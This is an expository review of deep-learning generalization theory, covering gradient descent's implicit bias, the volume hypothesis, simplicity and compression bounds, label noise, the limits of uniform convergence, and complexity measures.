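Inception's class contains networks that fit every training image but fail on new ones, yet training on true labels produces one that does well on new images. Researchers have looked for the reason in the training algorithm, the mapping from weights to functions, and the data. If a simple rule produces the true labels, a bound based on random guessing can guarantee a small error even for an enormous class. It is much less clear why real tasks should have such rules.

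### What gradient descent prefers

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest. When many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, it tends to favour some over others. Theorists call this tendency *implicit bias*, because nobody designed it. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), many researchers believe that this bias is key to generalization.

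The clearest case is linear regression with more weights than examples. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has to output 5 for its only training input, (1, 2). Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input, so if both weights start at zero, they move only along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), and they stop at (1, 2). This solution has the smallest *norm* of all, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Its norm is 2.24, compared with 3.16 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0).

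The same argument works for any number of examples. Weights that start at zero remain a combination of the training inputs. Any other solution differs from the one gradient descent finds by a vector at right angles to all those inputs, so its norm is larger. The starting point matters, though, because gradient descent that starts at (5, 0) stays there, since those weights already fit the data.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that this result might help explain how networks generalize, but they also found that a smaller norm does not always mean a lower error. When they preprocessed images of handwritten digits with a wavelet transform, the norm of the minimum-norm solution rose from about 220 to 390, but its test error halved.

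For networks, theorists have proposed that training similarly tends to find solutions that keep the decision boundary far from the training examples, or solutions in flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) questions whether such analyses depend too much on one optimizer and one loss function, since networks generalize with many different ones.

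### Drawing networks at random

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested how much the optimizer matters by removing it. They drew every weight of a network at random between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network labelled every training image correctly. The network was LeNet, an early image classifier, with more than 10,000 weights. Each task used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10.

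LeNet can fit such a small training set and still mislabel 10,000 test images. But the random networks that fitted the training images did about as well on new images as networks trained by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the usual version of gradient descent, which uses only a few examples per step. Chiang and colleagues explained this with the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more volume than those that don't, so almost any way of finding a fit will find one that generalizes well.

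The comparison covered only networks with similar training losses, measured after rescaling the weights. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that SGD would have done much better without this restriction. The method also can't handle realistic training sets. Coin tosses label all 32 images correctly about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and each extra image doubles that number. A network that favours the right patterns needs fewer attempts, but the number still rises very quickly as images are added.

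Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. Weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for LeNet and produce extreme outputs. Once such a network labels every training image correctly, its loss is close to zero, so the gradients nearly vanish and training stops improving it. On 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD from these weights reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, against 82.8% for random guessing. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of random guessing stayed about the same, because rescaling a layer does not change which label the network predicts.

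Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fitted the training images, and it improved nearly all of them. The best networks must therefore be rare among those that fit, at least with so few images. Extra width improved SGD but left random guessing mostly unchanged, while extra depth made random guessing worse and never helped SGD.

### How the comparison changes with more data

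Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion with larger training sets. In *High-entropy advantage in neural networks’ generalizability* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues used simulation methods from physics to estimate how much of weight space gives each level of performance. The most common kinds of network with a low training loss generally did better on new data than networks trained by SGD, especially when the networks were narrow.

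In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each set to +1 or −1, on ten-class problems with 30, 300 or 600 training images. Guessing weights at random would have taken far too long, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. How strongly the walk must avoid a combination in order to visit all of them equally shows how many weight settings produce that combination. The longest run took 645 hours.

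The table shows results for the smallest of the three networks. The column for random networks gives the most common test accuracy among those that fit every training image.

| Data set | Training images | Random networks | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |
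| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 points |

As the training set grew from 30 to 600 images, gradient-based training's advantage in accuracy shrank for every network on both data sets. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. But part of the decline may only reflect that rising accuracy leaves less room for a difference. On MNIST, the random networks in the table made 1.7 times as many mistakes as those trained by gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

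The answer may also depend on the shape of the network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, in which a model represents a table of numbers as a product of several matrices, which act as its layers. It proves that random guessing generalizes worse as the layers get wider and better as more are added. In their image classifiers, however, Peleg and Hein saw random guessing generalize worse with more layers.

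### Why random weights favour simple functions

Random networks can do well only if random weights tend to produce useful functions. As Pakman and colleagues recount, Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported in 2019 that random weights are many orders of magnitude more likely to produce some functions than others. A function's probability falls roughly exponentially as it gets more complex. Mingard and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2025, and found that changing the networks to weaken this bias toward simple functions made them generalize worse.

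*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) explains how giving every setting of a network's weights the same probability can favour simple functions. Suppose every program is a string of exactly one million bits, and the computer ignores everything after the first "END" marker. A program that takes 100 bits, including the marker, leaves 999,900 bits free, so a random string encodes it with probability 2^(−100). For a 200-bit program, the probability is only 2^(−200). If the rules allowed only strings with no spare bits, each valid program would be equally likely and short ones would lose their advantage.

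If all of a hidden unit's outgoing weights in a neural network are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. A function that needs few units can therefore be produced by many more weight settings than one that needs them all. Reordering the hidden units also produces duplicate settings, but about equally many for most functions, so it does little to favour simple ones.

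### A bound for guessing until the data are fitted

This preference leads to a bound that does not depend on the size of the class. Suppose the labels contain no errors, and let p be the probability that a randomly drawn network matches the *target*, the function that gives every input its correct label. The chance that none of the first T draws matches the target is (1 − p)^T, which is at most e^(−pT). With T = ln(2/δ)/p, or about 3.7/p draws for δ = 0.05, this chance is at most δ/2.

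A network that matches the target also fits the training data, so the learner stops guessing no later than the first match. The draws do not depend on the data, so someone could have listed the first T networks before collecting any examples. The list is a finite class of T hypotheses, and the learner returns one that makes no training mistakes. Using the other half of δ for the zero-error bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

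true error ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(2/δ) + ln ln(2/δ))/n.

At δ = 0.05, the last two terms add only 5 nats, so the bound is close to ln(1/p)/n. For p = 2^(−1000) and n = 50,000, it is 1.4%, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion, as long as p is the same. The procedure might take about 4 × 10^301 draws, so nobody could carry it out, but the bound still describes a typical network that fits the training data.

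The weighted bound gives almost the same limit for a network with a 1,000-bit description and no training mistakes. The network the learner returns here doesn't have to match the target or look simple, because its position in the list serves as its description.

Buzaglo and colleagues proved a version of this bound with slightly different constants. They also showed that, among networks that fit the training data, those that generalize badly are extremely rare when n is large compared with ln(1/p). In the example above, their formula implies that, for nearly every training set, fewer than one in 10^130 of the fitting networks have a true error of 5% or more. A training algorithm that generalizes badly on such a task would have to strongly favor these rare networks. The theorem can't rule this out for gradient descent, because gradient descent does not sample at random.

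The probability p depends on the unknown target. But a PAC-Bayes bound on the average error of all fitting networks can instead use the probability that a random network fits the training data, which is at least p. If the labels are coin tosses, this probability is typically no more than about 2^(−n), and the KL form of the bound limits the error to about 50%, the same as guessing. Nobody can measure this probability directly for a large training set. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates a related quantity, the volume of weight settings around a trained network that behave almost like it.

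### When a smaller network produces the labels

Buzaglo and colleagues found a lower limit on p by assuming that a narrow network, the *teacher*, produces all the labels. A wider network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units, one yes-or-no output and 2 bits per weight has about 1.1 million parameters. With 50,000 examples, the zero-error bound for the whole class is about 3,060%.

Suppose the teacher has only 20 units in each hidden layer. The wide network computes the same function if 20 units in each layer copy the teacher's weights and ignore the other 980. This fixes about 23,000 parameters, so the error limit for a randomly chosen network that fits the training data falls to 64%. Many practical networks also multiply the input of each unit by an adjustable scale. Setting a unit's scale and bias to zero switches it off without cutting its connections one by one. Copying the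 teacher then fixes only about 6,400 parameters, and the limit falls to 18%.

Real tasks have no known teacher. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match ResNet18's test error on ImageNet, about 30%. A teacher with one-eighth as many channels per layer as ResNet18, or about 241,000 parameters at 2 bits each, would be small enough. It would also have to label every image correctly, which no known network does, and the researchers could not check whether such a teacher exists.

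These calculations assume that each weight can take only a few values. With continuous weights, the chance of copying a teacher exactly is zero, so Madhow and Wang count the networks close enough to the teacher to give nearly the same outputs. For a teacher of width w and depth d and a network of width W and depth D, their error limit is proportional to wdWD/n, apart from logarithmic factors. The larger network has roughly W²D weights, so when W is much larger than wd, this limit is smaller than one based on the number of weights.

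### What label noise changes

The guessing argument fails if some training labels are wrong. A network that matches the target then doesn't fit the data, so the learner keeps guessing until it finds one that also reproduces the wrong labels.

Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, calculated the cost for two-class problems and networks with binary weights. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, recording which ones takes about n·H(ε) bits, where

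H(ε) = −ε·log₂ε − (1 − ε)·log₂(1 − ε).

They constructed a network that combines the teacher with a part that memorizes the wrong labels, using slightly more than n·H(ε) additional weights. The number of added weights grows in proportion to n, so dividing by n leaves a term that does not shrink as the training set grows. For large training sets, the KL form of the bound limits the error to about 1 − 2^(−H(ε)), which is 18% when 5% of the labels are wrong.

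Harel and colleagues proved that if the mistakes in the labels are unrelated to the inputs, a random network that fits the training labels has an error close to 2ε(1 − ε), or 9.5% in this example. This error is measured against new labels that are also wrong 5% of the time, so even the teacher would have an error of 5%. Measured against the correct labels, the random network errs about 5% of the time. Researchers call this *tempered* overfitting because the error is higher than the best possible but far lower than guessing would give.

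Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels when the weights are continuous. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, their limit can fall to about W·ε, where W is the network's width, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a network 1,000 units wide with 1% of labels wrong, W·ε is 10, or 1,000%, so the result is useful only when the network is narrow or very few labels are wrong.

### Structure in the data

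The optimizer and architecture can't fully explain generalization, because in Zhang and colleagues' experiment the same pair generalized when trained on true labels but not on random ones. In terms of the guessing bound, a random network has almost no chance of matching a random labelling of 50,000 images, while the true labels may follow a pattern that random networks produce far more often.

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several reasons why real data might contain simple patterns. One is that the world is simple, but they find this too sweeping to explain much. The success of machine learning may be evidence for this claim, but it is also what the claim is supposed to explain.

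People also shape data when they choose categories, collect examples and put them in a standard format. This could make patterns easier to find, even if nobody intends it. But this explanation is weaker for language models, which train on huge amounts of text that people wrote for other purposes.

A narrower approach is to explain generalization for one kind of data at a time. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who argue that natural images have distinctive statistics, including correlations among many pixels at once and patterns that recur across scales. On this view, deep networks do well on images because they are suited to finding such structure. Teney and colleagues found that the preference of standard ReLU networks for simple functions is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

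### The dispute over simplicity

Wilson's argument that description length explains generalization relies on a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for some solutions that does not rule out the others. A learner with this bias can use a very flexible model class, which Wilson illustrates with polynomials whose higher-order terms carry larger penalties. On three problems of different complexity, a 15th-order polynomial with such penalties did at least as well as a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one, whatever the amount of data. A 150th-order version fit structured data reasonably well and could also fit pure noise. In Wilson's view, large neural networks have a similar preference for solutions with short descriptions, and the weighted bound shows why that helps.

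Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree. They point out that in the classical theory, a theorem connects a small class to a small generalization gap, whatever the data are like. In newer explanations, simplicity is a property of an individual model, such as a low norm, smoothness or a short description, and models with this property should generalize, as Occam's razor seems to recommend. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that supports this inference in the way the classical theorem supports a preference for small classes.

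The weighted bound looks like a counterexample. With 50,000 examples, it guarantees that any network with a 1,000-byte description has a true error at most 23.6 percentage points above its training error. This holds for any distribution, including CIFAR-10 images with random labels. Every network has a true error of 90% on random labels, so the bound implies that probably no 1,000-byte network has a training error below about 66% on them.

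Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions, which is an assumption about the task. That is true, but the assumption concerns how well a short model can fit the data, not how large the gap between its training and test error can be. The classical theory has the same limitation, since a small class guarantees a small gap but may contain only bad models. So their claim that no comparable theorem exists is too strong in the case of description length.

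They have a better case against calling the result a vindication of simplicity. The proof relies only on the fact that few models can have short descriptions, so a code that gave short descriptions to bizarre functions would provide equally valid guarantees for them. The weighted bound also does not apply directly to low norm or smoothness. Bounds based on norms exist, but they treat all networks with a small enough norm as a class, and Sterkenburg and colleagues note that these bounds are typically vacuous for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

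Wilson's explanation is also limited when labels are noisy. A network that reproduces 50,000 two-class labels, 5% of them wrong at random, needs a description of at least about 14,300 bits, however simple the correct rule is. The KL form of the weighted bound then cannot guarantee an error much below 18%, although the best possible error is 5%. Theorists have shown that some linear models can fit noise with almost no loss of accuracy. Such a model combines a smooth part, which makes good predictions, with narrow spikes that reproduce the wrong labels. All the bits needed to describe the spikes count toward the description length, even though the spikes hardly affect predictions on new inputs.

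The larger gap in the explanation is that no theorem predicts that a network with a short description can fit real data, such as photographs of cats and ships. Once someone has found such a network with a low training error, the weighted bound guarantees that it generalizes. Lotfi and colleagues attribute their compressed networks' success to the structure in real data. To explain that success, someone would have to identify measurable properties of images and prove from them that a network with a short description can label the images accurately.

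## Whether any class-wide bound can match test accuracy

Inception's class includes networks that fit random labels, which makes it too large for a useful bound. One could instead count only the networks that training returns on real data. But *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) describes problems where every model in this smaller class has a tiny true error, yet the bound is still close to 100%. Other researchers have avoided this difficulty for some simple models, but not for deep networks.

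### The smallest class that could work

Training on photographs with their true labels may never produce the networks that memorize random labels, so a bound for real data could exclude those networks.

Nagarajan and Kolter took this idea as far as it can go. They fixed the data distribution, the training algorithm and all its random choices, such as the starting weights, so that each training set leads to exactly one model. Their definition then has three steps:

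1. Choose a collection of training sets with a total probability of at least 1 − δ.
2. Let the class contain only the models that training returns on those sets.
3. Find the largest difference, in either direction, between the true error of any model in the class and its error on any training set in the collection.

The *tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound* is the smallest value any choice of collection can give. A smaller class would leave out models that training returns, so no other two-sided uniform convergence bound can be lower. But step 3 compares each model with every training set in the collection, including those it was not trained on.

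### A training set with its noise reversed

The main example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight and labels the input by the sign of the total. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each with one useful number and a million noise numbers. The useful number is 0.063 if the label is +1 and −0.063 if it is −1. The noise numbers come from a normal distribution centred on zero, and their squares add up to about 32 in each example. The weights start at zero, and training multiplies each input by its label and adds the result to the weights.

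On any input, the useful number then contributes 4 points towards the correct label. The noise weights are a sum of the noise in the training examples, so each training example matches its own part of that sum and gains about 32 more points. The noise in a new example matches no part of the sum, so it contributes a random amount, typically about one point in either direction. The classifier therefore labels all the training examples correctly and mislabels about one new example in 26,000.

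Suppose we keep the labels and the useful numbers but reverse the sign of every noise number in the training set. Each example now scores about 4 − 32 = −28 points, so the classifier gets all 1,000 wrong. Yet the reversed set is exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero.

The collection can leave out at most a share δ of training sets. Each training set has its own reversed partner, so if δ is 5%, at most 10% of training sets are left out or have a partner that is. For nearly all the others, the class contains a model with a true error of about 0.004%, and the collection contains a training set on which that model's error is 100%. The bound is therefore more than 99.9%. Nagarajan and Kolter proved this in general for δ below 1/4, provided the ratio of noise numbers to training examples is large enough. The required ratio grows with the logarithm of n.

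Here the error on the reversed set is far above the true error, which a guarantee does not have to rule out. It only has to rule out a true error far above the training error, and no typical model in this class has one. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but they argue that existing techniques, including PAC-Bayes bounds, in effect limit the difference in both directions.

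The finite-class bound is a clear case because its one-sided and two-sided margins are almost the same. For any finite list that includes every classifier training could return here, the one-sided margin also exceeds 99.9 points. To get a smaller margin, a proof would have to show in some other way that the true errors are small, which the bound was supposed to establish.

This does not contradict the classical theory, in which uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that learnability is a property of a whole learning problem, while the puzzle about neural networks concerns a particular algorithm on a particular distribution.

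### Experiments on networks

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The network had to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, the test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The researchers then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The moved points were correctly labelled and as probable a random sample as the originals, but the network misclassified all of them. Its decision boundary bent so far around each training point that the nearest point on the other sphere fell on the wrong side. Near freshly drawn points, the boundary usually ran between the spheres, as it should.

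Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations near the training examples. The experiment supports this only for data with a convenient symmetry. It is unclear how to turn a set of photographs into an equally probable set that a good classifier gets entirely wrong. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that uniform convergence might still work if training includes explicit regularization.

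In a separate experiment on real data, the researchers trained five-layer networks on different numbers n of MNIST digits, updating the weights after every image. They then computed two published bounds that depend on the size of the weights. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data cuts the test error by a factor of about 2.7 and makes the bounds at least 4.8 times as large.

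The bounds rose because the weights moved further from their starting values as the training set grew. Even a crude bound based on the number of weights falls as 1/√n, so these refinements made the dependence on n worse. The bounds behaved better when each update used more images.

### Bounding a nearby model instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that a proof can apply uniform convergence to a surrogate close to the trained model. The average generalization gap of the trained model is the sum of three averages:

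- the trained model's true error minus the surrogate's true error
- the surrogate's generalization gap
- the surrogate's training error minus the trained model's training error

Uniform convergence only has to bound the gap between the surrogate's training error and test error. A good surrogate makes a few more training mistakes than the trained model, but it belongs to a class in which every model's training error is close to its test error.

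In one of their examples, the inputs are strings of bits. Suppose each input has 40 bits and there are 1,000 training examples. An artificial classifier gets an input wrong only if that input is not in the training set but its opposite, with all 40 bits flipped, is. It therefore gets at most 1,000 of about 1.1 trillion possible inputs wrong. But if we flip every bit in the training inputs, the classifier will almost certainly get the whole flipped set wrong, so uniform convergence fails as before.

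The surrogate discards the first 20 bits of each training input and fills them in at random for each prediction. Its average true error is the same as the original classifier's. On the flipped set, however, it makes a mistake only if the random bits match the 20 discarded ones, which has a chance of about one in a million. Negrea and colleagues' formula then limits the original classifier's average gap to about 0.7 percentage points.

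Their other example is linear regression with more weights than training examples and random noise in the labels. The trained model is the minimum-norm solution that fits the noisy labels, and the surrogate is the one that fits the same inputs with noise-free labels. Uniform convergence holds for the surrogates but not for the trained models.

These results bound only the average gap over possible training sets, not the gap for nearly every training set. The surrogates also require knowledge that a real learner lacks, such as the distribution of the inputs or the noise-free labels. In the regression example, the surrogate's training error on the noisy labels does not shrink as n grows. The proof needs other methods to compare the two models' true errors, so uniform convergence explains only part of the result.

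### Counting only models that fit the data

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, kept the trained model but considered, for each training set, only models with zero error on that set. This excludes Nagarajan and Kolter's troublesome pairs, because a classifier that gets every example in the reversed set wrong does not fit that set. Chervonenkis's 1963 zero-error bound has the same restriction, but Koehler and colleagues could apply the restriction even when the labels contain noise.

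They studied linear regression with normally distributed inputs, at least as many weights as examples, and squared error as the loss. Let T be the average squared length of an input, and let B be at least the norm of the correct weights. With high probability, every model that fits the training data exactly and has a norm of at most B satisfies

true error ≤ (1 + γ)·B²·T/n,

where γ shrinks towards zero as n grows.

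A model needs a larger norm to fit noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the correct weights have norm r, the smallest norm that fits is at most about r + σ√(n/T), provided that the variation in the inputs is spread over many more than n directions. Using this value for B gives a limit of about

(σ + r√(T/n))².

With σ² = 0.5, r = 0.7 and T/n = 0.01, the limit is about 0.60, while no model can have an error below 0.5. As T/n shrinks, the limit approaches the best possible error, even though the model has fitted all the noise. Earlier bounds of this form had a large constant in front, which would have kept them well above the best possible error.

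The result also covers models whose norm is above the minimum. A norm 10% above the minimum raises the limit by only 21%. This supports the idea that these models generalize because their norm is low, which the surrogate argument does not show.

In exchange, Koehler and colleagues had to assume normally distributed inputs and a linear model. The general version of their theorem also has a large constant, so at δ = 0.05 it applies only with more than about 13,000 examples. They expect similar results for other inputs but describe deep neural networks as a remaining challenge.

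### Ranking networks by complexity

Even if nobody can prove a tight bound for deep networks, some measurable property of a trained network might still predict how well it generalizes. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 such properties, called *complexity measures*, on over 10,000 image classifiers. Their main experiment varied seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, with three choices for each, giving 2,187 combinations. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 until all had about the same low training loss, so that training performance would not indicate which networks generalized better.

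They scored each measure by its *rank correlation* with the generalization gap. The score is 1 if the measure puts every pair of networks in the right order, −1 if it gets every pair backwards, and about 0 if it is no better than chance. A measure can score well by tracking one influential setting; one that tracked only depth would score 0.36. The researchers therefore also compared networks that differ in a single setting and averaged the results over all seven settings, which lowers the depth-only measure's score to 0.11.

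| Measure | All networks | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on how much each layer can stretch its input | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Variation in the gradients at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Actual gap plus random errors of about 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

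The worst measure in the table comes from a proven bound. The best practical one is *sharpness*, which is high if small changes to the weights can cause many training mistakes. When only one setting changed, sharpness tracked the gap between training and test accuracy slightly better than a noisy measurement of the gap itself did.

Ranking networks is different from bounding their errors. A measure that always equals 1,000 times the gap would rank every network correctly but be useless as an upper limit. A bound of 16% for two networks with errors of 5% and 15% is valid and informative for both, but does not show which is better. Sharpness may help someone choose between designs, but its score in these tests does not guarantee anything about a particular network.

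The rankings are also less dependable than the averages suggest. Jiang and colleagues tested only fairly small convolutional networks on two image datasets. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) evaluated 24 measures derived from theirs and looked for the conditions where each did worst. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of changing the training set size, but every measure had at least one experimental condition where it always predicted the wrong direction of change. *Position* (2025) likewise argues that many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile.

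### Bounds that must be tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that, for large classes, no formula for a generalization bound can be *uniformly tight*, meaning close to the true error for every combination of algorithm and distribution.

Seldin's example of a college with 2n students, where the learner sees the birthdays of n, shows why. Suppose one learner always returns the same list of "even" and "odd" labels, which happens to be entirely correct. Another copies the labels it has seen and guesses the rest, so its true error is about 25% or more. Both could return the same list after seeing the same students. A formula that uses only the list and the sample would then give both learners the same error estimate, which must be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points for at least one of them.

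The theorem applies to any class with a large VC dimension d when n is at most d/2. Any estimate of the true error that depends only on the class, the training set and the returned hypothesis can then be wrong by at least about

(d − n)/(4d),

which is never less than 1/8. Such failures are not confined to a few strange cases. Either the estimate fails about half the time for learners like the one with the correct list, or it fails about half the time for learners that choose arbitrarily among the hypotheses that fit.

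A formula that also takes the algorithm into account could tell the two learners apart, but Gastpar and colleagues proved a limit for this case too. They consider a collection of T possible distributions in two groups, with T₁ in the second group, and assume that:

- every algorithm has a true error of at least α with probability greater than β, when the distribution is a random member of the collection
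- samples from the two groups are hard to tell apart, with a total variation distance of at most 1 − γ (this distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones that never overlap)
- the algorithm in question does well on the first group, with an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ

Any estimate of its error is then wrong by more than (α − ε)/2 with probability at least

(γ − 1 + (β − δ)·T/T₁)/2.

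An algorithm that does well on the first group must often do badly on the second, and the training set may not reveal which group it came from.

One example uses *parity rules*, which check whether an odd number of chosen bits are 1. Any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that returns one has a true error of either 0% or 50% when the correct rule is also a parity rule. Gastpar and colleagues studied learners that favour a particular family of parity rules and see fewer examples than there are bits in an input. For each such learner, any estimate of the true error has at least a 14% chance of being wrong by at least 25 points under some correct rule. In a similar problem with 11 labels, the estimate is little better than a coin toss, with a more than 40% chance of being wrong by about 45 points.

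Some networks can learn parity rules by gradient descent, but parity rules are very unlike the patterns in photographs. The theorems also do not rule out several kinds of bound. A bound can be tight if it applies only to suitable distributions, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend bounds of this kind. One example is the bound for guessing random networks until one fits the data, which is small only when random networks are likely enough to match the target. The theorems do not apply to bounds that use held-out data either, because those data provide information that is not in the training set. Gastpar and colleagues object that a validation score gives little insight into why a model generalizes.

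They also acknowledge that uniform tightness may not matter in practice. Someone who wants to certify one network can compute a bound and see whether it is low enough. If it is, the guarantee holds even if the same formula gives an error bound of 100% for most other networks.

### What this means for compressed models

Bounds for compressed networks are compatible with Nagarajan and Kolter's results. In their linear example, setting the million noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with one useful weight, which has a short description and therefore a low bound. Their theorem rules out only using uniform convergence to extend this guarantee to the original classifier, whose noise weights depend on the whole training set. They suggest that compressing a deep network, or adding noise to its weights, may yield useful bounds because it suppresses fluctuations like those in the noise weights,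 but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

The disagreement method of Bazinet and colleagues avoids the obstacle because it uses new, unlabelled inputs. In the linear example, the original and compressed classifiers disagree on about one new input in 26,000, so a test on 10,000 unlabelled inputs would probably find no disagreements. That result would show with 95% confidence that the original's true error is at most 0.03 percentage points above the compressed classifier's.
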